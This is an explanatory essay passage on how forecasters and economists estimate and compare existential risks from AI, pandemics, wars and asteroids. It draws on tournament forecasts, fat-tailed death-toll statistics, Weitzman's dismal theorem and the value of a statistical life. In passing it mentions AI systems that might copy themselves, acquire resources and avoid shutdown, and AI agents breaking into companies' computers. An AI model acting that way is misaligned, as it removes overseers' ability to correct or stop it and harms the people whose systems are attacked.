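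When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. Their estimates would probably change less than the public's, because most of the experts had already thought about AI risk and superforecasters work with probabilities regularly. But a smaller effect could still change the ranking. The superforecasters' percentages imply an expected death toll from AI about 360 times that from a one-kilometre asteroid. If the second format cut their AI estimates 600-fold, a thousandth of its effect on the public, AI would rank below the asteroid, whose estimate is based on craters and wouldn't change.

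Nobody can check which format gives more accurate estimates of extinction risk, but researchers can compare formats on rare events with known frequencies. Karger tried this informally with his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, who first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After he gave her the figure for lightning as a reference point, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. One guess is weak evidence, but early results from an experiment with a few hundred people also suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers than others.

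Asking people to estimate a tiny probability may distort their answer. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the institute's plans, describes a long-known instability in which people usually treat tiny chances as zero, but overweight them once asked to think about them. Forecasters who spend months thinking about extinction could therefore give figures that are too high, while everyone else could be ignoring a real risk.

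### The wording of the question

The research group AI Impacts has polled AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. In its third poll, in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues gathered answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences and journals. Different groups of respondents saw different versions of the question about extinction.

| What the researchers estimated | Median |
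|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Chance that human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same outcome | 10% |

Losing control is one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median for loss of control was twice the overall median, as it had been in the 2022 poll. The figures come from different groups, so no respondent need have contradicted themselves. A likely explanation is that naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. Limiting the question to the next century should have lowered the answers of anyone who saw some danger after that, but the median stayed the same.

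The choice of which figure to report also affects how readers interpret such a survey. In 2022, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome such as extinction, while 48% gave at least a 10% chance. A summary that reports only the 48% figure is accurate, but it sounds much more alarming than one that reports only the median.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the 2023 poll with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on threats to humanity's existence. Critics say the movement's preoccupation with speculative scenarios distracts society from the harm AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They may be right about how society should divide its attention, but their criticism doesn't show whether 5% is too high.

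Medians depend even more on who answers and what they are asked to assume. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 who completed surveys before and after the event, the median estimate afterwards was a 70% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from *unimpeded* AI development. People who attend such an event are unlikely to be typical even of Harvard. The question also excluded futures in which governments or companies step in. Someone who answered 70% but saw only an even chance that development would go unimpeded could put the overall risk as low as 35%.

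Forecasting specialists can also make mistakes with wording. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, revised its first report on the panel after critics pointed out an error involving a question about how panellists would later judge AI progress. A forecast of how people will judge an event can differ from a forecast of the event itself. For example, if rapid progress has a 30% chance and only 60% of the panel would recognise it, the expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" is 18%.

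### The record on AI progress

Forecasts of extinction can't be scored, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
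| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters underestimated progress more than the experts did. The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the superforecasters' probability. If the four results were independent, these ratios would multiply:

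2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

If the four results were independent, together they would favor the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by 65 to 1. But all four depended on how quickly the same kind of model improved, so together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one result alone, perhaps 3 to 1.

Someone who began by trusting the two groups equally would put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.7%, halfway between 0.38% and the experts' 3%. Odds of 3 to 1 in the experts' favor would raise the estimate to 2.3%, and odds of 65 to 1 would raise it to almost 3%. Even if the experts proved much better at predicting AI progress, the estimate would less than double, and it should rise only if people who predict progress well also predict danger well.

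The tournament gives little support for that assumption. Participants' short-range accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on the long-term risks. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, partly because the experts did worse on climate technology. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The experts in each field may simply have expected faster change, which was right for AI but wrong for hydrogen.

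Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many people's forecasts did better than most individuals. The algorithms succeeded partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. An algorithm that assumes no change will be right every year until the first catastrophe, so its good record is very weak evidence of whether one is coming.

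By the spring of 2026, the groups' expectations about AI progress had moved much closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Both groups also expected AI to affect society more than they had the previous summer.

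The panel's short-term forecasts may still have been too cautious. Its members forecast the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI model would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April. On 8 May, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

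These timelines can be combined with results from a survey that followed the 2022 tournament. When asked to assume that human-replacing AI would arrive by 2070, superforecasters raised their estimates of extinction risk from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The 2026 panel's superforecasters gave AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by 2047 (80% × 50%). If that is the chance that the survey's assumption holds, the risk is at least 0.4% (40% × 1%). The experts gave about 60% by 2065, which implies a risk of at least 3.6% (60% × 6%). The calculation is rough, because the two definitions of advanced AI differ and views of its danger may have changed since 2022. But it suggests that shorter timelines alone roughly double the estimates and leave most of the gap between the groups in place.

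### Why discussion did not close the gap

During the tournament, the experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Many experts also dropped out, which makes it hard to tell how much of the change came from the arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion moved neither side materially.

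One possible explanation was that people had spread their effort over too many topics. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute therefore brought together 22 people to discuss only AI for eight weeks. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 worried participants were all experts, referred by people in effective altruism, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

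The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

The institute also asked whether the groups disagreed because they expected different things in the next few years. Participants looked for cruxes, questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

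The sceptics' own numbers show why. They gave such a finding a chance of about 1%, and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A consistent forecaster's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. If the finding never came, their new estimate x would have to satisfy:

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x = 0.1%

This makes x about 0.091%. The sceptics were willing to change their estimate tenfold, but they thought there was a 99% chance that they would see no evidence to justify doing so.

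The groups disagreed about the longer term. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But the median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the worried group. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

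Over a thousand years, the two groups' estimates were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being. The sceptics' 0.12% by 2100 therefore partly reflects their belief that the danger will come later. Their figures would still put AI much lower in a ranking for this century, but both groups' figures imply that AI could eventually be dangerous.

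The two groups also had deeper disagreements that more evidence about AI might not settle. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

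The sceptics have good reason to be cautious, because an argument with five steps, each with an 80% chance of being right given the ones before, has only a 33% chance of holding. The worried participants could reply that, in their view, it is survival that requires many things to go right. People can reach very different numbers depending on whether they frame the same future as a chain of failures or a chain of successes, and neither framing provides a rule for choosing the steps.

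The choice of experts also affects the result. The worried group's final median of 20% is more than six times the tournament experts' 3% for extinction, though part of the difference arises because the worried group was forecasting a broader outcome than extinction. Karger acknowledges that the tournament's experts were a convenience sample, younger than experts generally are and with some links to effective altruism. Forecasters within each group also disagreed, which the medians don't show. Among the superforecasters who gave a figure above zero, the highest estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest.

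### Judged and measured probabilities

One argument against putting AI catastrophe on the same scale as asteroids is that a probability, strictly speaking, is the frequency of an event over many repetitions. Asteroid impacts repeat and leave craters that can be counted. In 2022, Jean-Marc Salotti used the Moon's impact record to estimate the chance of an extinction-level asteroid in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. AI catastrophe has no such record, so on this view a figure like "3%" describes only a forecaster's state of mind.

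The asteroid figure also involves judgement. Nobody has seen how a modern society copes with a giant impact, so the size of asteroid that would kill everyone is an estimate. Karger points out that some cases fall in between. Last year's records give a good estimate of this year's deaths from lightning, but a weaker estimate of deaths in 50 years, because technology may change how people live. Past frequencies become less relevant gradually, with no sharp boundary between one kind of probability and another.

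The main argument for comparing the two is that both can guide a choice. Suppose someone could remove either the risk of extinction from AI or a known 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction from something else. If they would remove the AI risk, they are treating it as more likely than 1 in 1,000. Changing the known chance until they have no preference reveals the probability they act on, and the same procedure works for asteroids. (An ordinary bet on extinction wouldn't work, because nobody would be left to collect.)

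Refusing to give a probability for AI catastrophe doesn't avoid comparing it with other risks. The AI scientist Yann LeCun has declined to state an exact probability, but has said that AI is less likely than an asteroid to cause human extinction. That ranking implies an upper limit on the risk from AI. A government that funds telescopes to look for asteroids but spends nothing on AI safety has also compared the two risks, at least implicitly.

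In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy applies this reasoning to biological catastrophes, using the tournament's forecasts to weigh the benefits of science against its dangers. Clancy treats the forecasts as the "gold standard" but accepts that they may be wrong, and argues that anyone who rejects them has to show why something else should be the default. Karger advises adding more uncertainty to the inputs of such calculations, because the format of the question may have influenced the forecasts.

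*The Probability Conflation* (2023), written by people who work in risk and insurance as a reply to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and colleagues, disputes that refining subjective probabilities helps at all. The paper argues that decision-makers are usually poorly equipped to use probabilities, and questions whether moving an estimate from 15% to 17% has ever made a practical difference. A change that small probably wouldn't matter for AI. But estimates for AI are as far apart as 0.1% and 20%, or 1 in 30 million and 2%, and differences that large would change almost any decision about how much to spend.

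A more serious difficulty is uncertainty about the model behind the number. Engineers estimate the risk of a nuclear accident by listing the ways a reactor can fail, giving each step a probability and combining them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this method assumes people can identify most failures in advance. That assumption doesn't hold for general-purpose AI, which operates in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. Experts disagree about which scenarios are possible as well as how likely each one is. Adding up the probabilities of the listed scenarios leaves out any that nobody thought of, so the total can be too low even if every listed probability is right. Jackson and colleagues describe one approach that produces bands of risk and records the assumptions behind them.

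Doubts about the model affect measured risks as well. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Salotti's calculation gives a risk of 1 in 300 million. If, for illustration, the calculation has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the true risk in that case is 1 in 100,000, the second part of the formula comes to 1 in 100 million. The total is then about 1 in 75 million, which is four times the calculated figure, and three quarters of it comes from judgement.

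Doubt about the argument behind an estimate tends to raise a tiny calculated risk by a large factor, but it usually changes an estimate of a few per cent by much less. If someone thinks the reasoning behind a 3% estimate for AI has an even chance of being wrong, and that the risk would then be 0.1%, the combined estimate is 1.55%, so even heavy doubt only roughly halves it. Ord and colleagues tested their idea on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth, and found that doubt about the argument could be a serious problem there.

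Humanity's survival record puts a firm upper limit on the risk of extinction from asteroids, but not on the risk from AI, which our ancestors never faced. Snyder-Beattie (2019) derives a limit for all natural causes of extinction from the fact that our species has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would be about 10%. The yearly risk is therefore almost certainly below the first figure and probably below the second. The longer record of the genus *Homo* makes it likely that the risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.009% from 2022 to 2100.

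This supports stating AI risk as a range, which can still settle some comparisons. The tournament's medians for extinction from AI by 2100 run from 0.38% to 3%, and even the lower figure is more than 40 times Snyder-Beattie's likely upper limit on extinction risk from all natural causes. The medians for extinction from nuclear war run from 0.074% to 0.55%, which overlaps the range for AI. Medians also understate the uncertainty, since they don't reflect dissenters such as LeCun or any effect of the answer format. A range that included the public's estimate of 1 in 30 million would no longer place AI clearly above natural causes.

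## How should losses with no clear upper limit be valued?

Even people who agree on the chance of a catastrophe can disagree about its expected loss, which also depends on how many people would die. The calculations so far assumed that a catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of humanity, but real death tolls vary widely. Most epidemics and wars kill relatively few people, a handful kill tens of millions, and the average depends mainly on that handful.

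### A worked example

A distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, also called a power law. If every event kills at least m people, the chance that one kills at least x people is:

P(x or more deaths) = (m/x)^α

The tail exponent, α, determines how quickly events become rarer as their death tolls rise, and a lower exponent means a fatter tail. With an exponent of 1, a tenfold increase in the death toll makes an event ten times rarer. With 1.5 it makes the event about 32 times rarer, and with 0.5 only about three times rarer.

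If death tolls had no limit, the mean would be infinite for any exponent of 1 or less, because the tolls would grow at least as fast as their chances shrank. But no disaster can kill more people than there are. Suppose that deaths start at 1 million and cannot exceed 8 billion, and scale up the remaining probabilities so that they still add up to 100%. The mean death toll per event is then:

- exponent 1.5: 3 × 1 million × (1 − √(1/8,000)) ≈ 3 million
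- exponent 1: 1 million × ln(8,000) ≈ 9 million
- exponent 0.5: √(1 million × 8 billion) ≈ 89 million

| Tail exponent | Median deaths | Mean deaths | Chance of over 1 billion deaths | Share of expected deaths from those events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.6 million | 3 million | 0.003% | 2% |
| 1 | 2 million | 9 million | 0.09% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 3.9 million | 89 million | 2% | 65% |

The mean grows thirtyfold from the first row to the last, but the median grows only about two and a half times. Someone who had seen a few events of each kind would probably think the kinds were similar.

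A single worst-case scenario can't show the difference either, because it fixes only one point on the curve, and curves with very different tails can pass through that point. Suppose two hazards each have a 1% chance in five years of killing at least a million people, one with an exponent of 1.5 and the other with 0.5. A register that used "at least a million deaths" as its scenario would put both in the same square, although their expected tolls are about 30,000 and 890,000 deaths.

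Officials could add a second scenario with 100 million deaths. Its chance would be about 0.001% for the first hazard and 0.09% for the second, which is 90 times higher. But both chances would still score 1 on the British bands. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) makes a related objection to forecasting one number for pandemic deaths, because the mean lies so far out that people almost never observe it.

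### The tail for pandemics

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected data on 72 epidemics that killed at least 1,000 people, from the Plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for nearly 40% of the deaths.

They fitted a curve to the tail of the distribution, the 25 or so epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people. Since no epidemic can kill more people than are alive, they first stretched the scale of death tolls so that the world's population corresponded to infinity, then fitted the curve and converted the results back. The tail exponent was about 0.62. For epidemics above the threshold, the curve gave an average of 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. Its average is higher because it allows for epidemics worse than any so far.

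Old death tolls are unreliable, so Cirillo and Taleb repeated the analysis on 10,000 copies of the data with each toll varied by up to 20% either way. They also ran it on another 10,000 copies with one to seven epidemics removed. Both tests pointed to an exponent below 1. But their estimate is uncertain enough that an exponent of 1.7 is within two standard errors of it. In the worked example, an exponent of 0.62 would give a mean of about 48 million deaths, and 1.7 would give about 2.4 million.

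*Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) reanalysed the same data and found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve, fits equally well. A log-normal's tail eventually thins faster than a power law's, and its mean is finite even without a cap. Corral also generated artificial epidemics from a log-normal distribution and could not distinguish them from the real ones with the tests Cirillo and Taleb had used. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (Corral, 2020) reported that a power law fitted as well as a log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics.

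Corral also objected that the list is badly incomplete. It contains only one epidemic, the Black Death, that began between the Japanese smallpox of 735 and the English sweating sickness of 1485. Removing a few epidemics at random doesn't correct for the ones that nobody recorded.

The log-normal curve doesn't remove the risk of a very large pandemic, although the choice of curve matters a great deal for whether the mean is infinite. If we cut off Corral's fitted curve at eight billion deaths, the average toll among epidemics with at least 1,000 deaths is about 11.5 million, compared with 7 million for the same group on Cirillo and Taleb's figures.

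In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) used a different list of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with known death tolls for 182. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and modern treatments had changed how epidemics ended. They measured the share of the world's population that an epidemic killed per year and found a tail exponent of 0.71. This is close to Cirillo and Taleb's figure but measures something else, since a plague that lasts for decades can kill millions while killing only a small share of the world's population in any one year.

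The frequency of epidemics changed much more than the shape of the tail. Marani and colleagues estimated that the world could expect an epidemic as intense as the 1918 flu once in 91 years at the rate of new epidemics around 1918, but only once in 400 years at the rate from 2000 to 2019. If new diseases emerged three times as often, the interval would fall from 400 years to 127.

In a conference summary, Marani and colleagues extended the curve to pandemics that kill most of humanity and estimated that they occur less than 12,000 years apart on average. That implies a chance of at least 0.65% from 2022 to 2100, not far below the superforecasters' 1% for a natural pathogen that kills more than a tenth of humanity. But killing half the world in a year would take an epidemic nearly 90 times as intense as the 1918 flu, the most intense on record, and the data don't show that the curve holds at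 that intensity.

### The tail for wars

Wars give similar exponents. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts over two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 casualties, and found exponents between 0.63 and 0.67. They scaled the tolls to today's population and estimated that the average conflict above their threshold of 145,000 deaths would kill about 37 million people, roughly twice the average in the record.

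*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) uses better records over a shorter period, covering battle deaths in 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Its exponent of 1.53 is for the chance of exactly x deaths. Subtracting 1 gives 0.53, the comparable exponent for the chance of at least x deaths. If the pattern continues, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43% in any hundred years. Clauset also found that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last about another century before it clearly differed from chance.

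*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) suggests why the distribution of war severity has such a fat tail. In yearly records from 1946 to 2008, fighting was about as likely to become ten or even a hundred times deadlier the next year as to become less deadly by the same factor. Very large civil wars tended to de-escalate, but the risk of escalation persisted in wars between states. The evidence on wars between states is thin because the data include only 22 of them.

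Extending these curves to extinction is much less reliable than using them for another world war. Clauset's exponent has a margin of error of 0.07 either way. At the low end of that range, about one in 600 of the wars large enough for his curve to apply would kill eight billion people, compared with about one in 4,300 at the high end.

*How Bad Could a War Get?*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, found seven works that fitted power laws to war deaths, with exponents from 0.35 to 0.74 on the scale used here. Only two tested other curves, and both found that those fitted as well. The review also reports an objection to an earlier estimate that put the chance of an extinction-level war this century at just under 1%. The objection is that a war would probably stop before it killed everyone, since few people would be left to fight once 90% were dead. The political scientists Cioffi-Revilla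 and Midlarsky argued that public pressure and the difficulty of managing an enormous war limit its size. The review found these explanations unconvincing and saw no technological limit below extinction, given nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and autonomous weapons.

### Why AI has no such data

Estimating how likely the largest losses are requires data on many events of different sizes, and AI has caused no catastrophes. Smaller incidents, such as AI agents breaking into companies' computers, are poor substitutes because their harm isn't measured on the same scale as mass deaths. Even a long list of incidents would describe older AI systems, which may differ from newer ones, whereas pandemics still spread from person to person as they did in 1918.

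The 2022 tournament's forecasts offer a substitute based on judgement. Extinction means about ten times as many deaths as the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe, so if a power law connected the two, its exponent would be:

α = log₁₀(chance of catastrophe ÷ chance of extinction)

For the superforecasters' figures on AI, that is log₁₀(2.13 ÷ 0.38), or about 0.75.

| Hazard | Superforecasters | Experts |
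|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Engineered pathogens | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Natural pathogens | 2.7 | 1.9 |

For nuclear weapons and natural pathogens, these exponents are well above the historical ones for wars and epidemics. Forecasters evidently expected the tail to thin out as the death toll approached the whole population. Both groups gave AI a fat tail all the way to extinction. These figures describe forecasters' beliefs, and an AI catastrophe might not follow a power law. It could, for example, kill either very few people or everyone.

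### The dismal theorem

Martin Weitzman proved in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that a lack of data can fatten the tail of a probability distribution, so that extreme losses are assigned more probability. His example was global warming, where nobody knows how strongly temperatures will respond to greenhouse gases, but the argument applies to any loss without a known limit.

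It begins with the common assumption that an extra pound is worth more to people when they are poor. Let C be future consumption as a fraction of today's. Marginal utility, the value of a little more consumption, is then C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, an extra pound is worth four times as much when consumption halves, and 10,000 times as much when it falls to a hundredth of today's level.

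Now write C as e^y, so that a negative y means a fall in consumption. Marginal utility becomes e^(−ηy). To find its expected value, multiply it by the probability density f(y) and add up over every possible outcome:

expected marginal utility = ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

Weitzman uses this quantity to measure how much people should give up today to secure one extra unit of consumption in the future.

If y follows a bell curve with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, the answer is finite:

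expected marginal utility = e^(−ημ + η²s²/2)

Terrible outcomes have a very high marginal utility, but the bell curve makes them rarer even faster than their marginal utility rises.

In practice, people have to infer s from n past observations, which leave some chance that the true spread is much larger than it looks. A careful forecaster therefore averages over many bell curves, including some very wide ones. The result is a Student's t distribution, whose tail shrinks only in proportion to 1/|y|^(n + k), where k reflects what the forecaster knew beforehand.

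This makes the sum infinite, because exponential growth eventually overtakes any power. Suppose η = 2 and n + k = 10, and ignore constant factors. At y = −10, marginal utility times density is e^20 ÷ 10^10, or about 0.05. At y = −20 it is about 23,000, and at y = −50 it is more than 10^26. Worse outcomes keep adding more to the total. More observations push the problem further into the tail, but no finite number of them removes it.

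Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it implies that society should be willing to give up everything it produces to avoid such a risk. He concluded more generally that, other things being equal, a small chance of disaster deserves more weight when people know less about it. People tend to do the opposite and leave speculative risks out of the calculation, as officials do when they limit a scenario to what has good evidence behind it.

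### Bounding the loss

At y = −20, consumption would be about one five-hundred-millionth of today's. Nobody could live on that, so the infinite total comes from outcomes in which everyone would already be dead. If extinction is the worst possible outcome, the loss should stop growing at extinction.

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), the climate economist William Nordhaus agreed that the choice of distribution matters, but concluded that the theorem requires special conditions that many uncertain situations don't meet. His later draft (2010) describes these as conditions on the structure of uncertainty and on aversion to risk. Robert Pindyck, who contributed to a 2011 symposium alongside Nordhaus and Weitzman (2011), argued that unlimited marginal utility makes little sense. If marginal utility has a limit, its expected value is finite even when the tail is fat, and a thin-tailed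 risk can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

Weitzman had already proposed a limit in his original paper. He based it on the value of a statistical life, which economists calculate by dividing what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death by the size of the reduction. He extended the idea to the death of a whole civilisation. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he agreed that removing the infinity is easy, but pointed out that the answer then depends heavily on how one removes it. If η is 2 and the worst outcome leaves people with 1% of today's consumption, marginal utility can't exceed 10,000 times today's level. If it leaves them with 0.01%, the limit is 100 million times, and past data can't show which limit is right.

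Nordhaus also hoped that people could correct course once they learned how bad climate change would be. Weitzman replied that about 35% of the carbon dioxide people add to the air is still there after a century. Waiting to learn more is sensible when people can undo a mistake, but much less sensible for AI if the mistake is losing control of it for good.

Nordhaus and Pindyck are right that nobody should take the infinity literally, but as Weitzman replied, the ranking can still depend in practice on the limit chosen. Suppose hazard A has a 20% chance this century of causing an event with an exponent of 1.5, hazard B has a 1% chance of causing one with an exponent of 0.5, and either event would kill at least 1 million people.

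| Largest possible death toll | Expected deaths from A | Expected deaths from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 580,000 | 320,000 |
| 8 billion | 590,000 | 890,000 |

Raising the limit barely changes A but nearly triples B, and B overtakes A when the limit reaches about 3.5 billion deaths. Two analysts could agree on the chance of each event and on both exponents, yet rank the hazards differently because one thinks no disaster would kill half of humanity.

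### Extinction and future generations

The world's population limits the number of deaths, but not necessarily the size of the loss, because extinction would also prevent all future lives. Some people think this makes extinction far worse than a disaster that kills 99% of humanity. Others think that people who never exist lose nothing, so only present lives count.

The table uses the tournament's forecasts for events by 2100 to show how much this matters. As before, each catastrophe short of extinction kills a tenth of a population of eight billion. The "with future people" columns add 100 billion lives to the loss from extinction, roughly 750 years of births at today's rate. Pathogens include natural and engineered ones.

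| Expected lives lost | Superforecasters: present people | Superforecasters: with future people | Experts: present people | Experts: with future people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 44 million | 424 million | 312 million | 3.3 billion |
| Nuclear weapons | 37 million | 111 million | 104 million | 654 million |
| Pathogens | 15 million | 27 million | 104 million | 1.1 billion |

On the superforecasters' figures, AI is slightly worse than nuclear weapons if only present people count, and almost four times as bad if future people count too. On the experts' figures, nuclear weapons and pathogens are equally bad if only present people count, but pathogens are much worse if future people count too. The more weight future people receive, the closer the ranking comes to one based on the chance of extinction alone.

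AI comes first in all four columns, so on these forecasts its rank doesn't depend on valuing future people, though the size of its lead does. The calculation leaves out disasters that people survive but never recover from, such as a permanent dictatorship, which could be almost as bad for future generations as extinction.

### What it is worth spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones puts a price on the risk to people alive today. He starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers use as the value of one life. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that comes to $5,000 a year, so Jones concludes that spending about 5% of GDP a year could be justified if it was effective enough.

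His more detailed model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the cases he considered, without valuing future generations. In *preventing the terminator scenario*, a post on the paper, Klement reports 8.3% of GDP for one version of the risk and 5.9% for a case where spending removes only 20% of the risk instead of half. The figure rises to 29.5% when people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren.

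Jones compares this with COVID-19, when the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. This shows that a rich country will accept costs of this size, but not that the amount was right. Americans could also see people dying of COVID-19, which made the sacrifice easier to accept than it would be for a risk that was only forecast.

Jones in effect uses the kind of limit that Weitzman proposed. Valuing a life at $10 million makes the result large but finite, and doubling either that value or the probability of extinction would double what people should pay to remove the risk. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 makes removing that risk worth $38,000 per person, or about $490 a year over 78 years. Salotti's estimate for an extinction-level asteroid, 1 in 300 million over the next century, makes removing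 that risk worth about three cents per person for the whole century.

These amounts are what it would be worth paying to remove a risk entirely, but spending might reduce the risk by much less. They also apply the value of a statistical life well beyond its usual purpose. Economists infer that value from choices about small risks, such as the extra pay people accept for a slightly dangerous job. Nobody can pay more than they have, so scaling the value up to a large risk can produce sums that people would never agree to pay.

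In an earlier paper, Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for the rapid economic growth that AI might bring. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a summary and extension of that paper for non-economists, finds that the case for accepting high risks weakens if the economy would also grow without advanced AI. An expected-loss ranking leaves out AI's economic benefits, so a high rank for AI doesn't by itself show that people should stop developing it.

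### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

If the possible loss has no limit, a tiny chance of it can outweigh everything else. Suppose a stranger offers to save a quadrillion lives in return for your wallet. Even if you think there is only a one-in-a-trillion chance that he can do it, the expected gain is 1,000 lives, which is worth far more than a wallet. If you refuse, he can promise to save more. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, and they call the willingness to accept such offers, however small the chance, "fanaticism". A government that reasoned this way might neglect hospitals to guard against whichever disaster was claimed to have the largest losses.

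One answer is to put a limit on how much any outcome can matter. If nothing can be worse than losing a trillion lives, a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster never counts for more than losing one life. But near the limit, making a disaster much larger hardly makes it count as worse, and the choice of limit is as arbitrary as it was in the argument between Weitzman and Nordhaus.

Another answer is to ignore any chance below some threshold, such as one in a billion. Most people do this in daily life, but it fails in the same way as a risk matrix. If an analyst splits one risk into many separate routes, every route can fall below the threshold, and the whole risk is then ignored.

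A third answer is to assign lower probabilities to more extravagant claims. Few people could save a quadrillion lives, so the promise is a reason for doubt. If the probability falls faster than the promised benefit grows, larger promises become worth less. This handles the stranger's promise quite well, but it assumes that the tail is thin. Weitzman argued that people don't know enough about some real risks to assume that.

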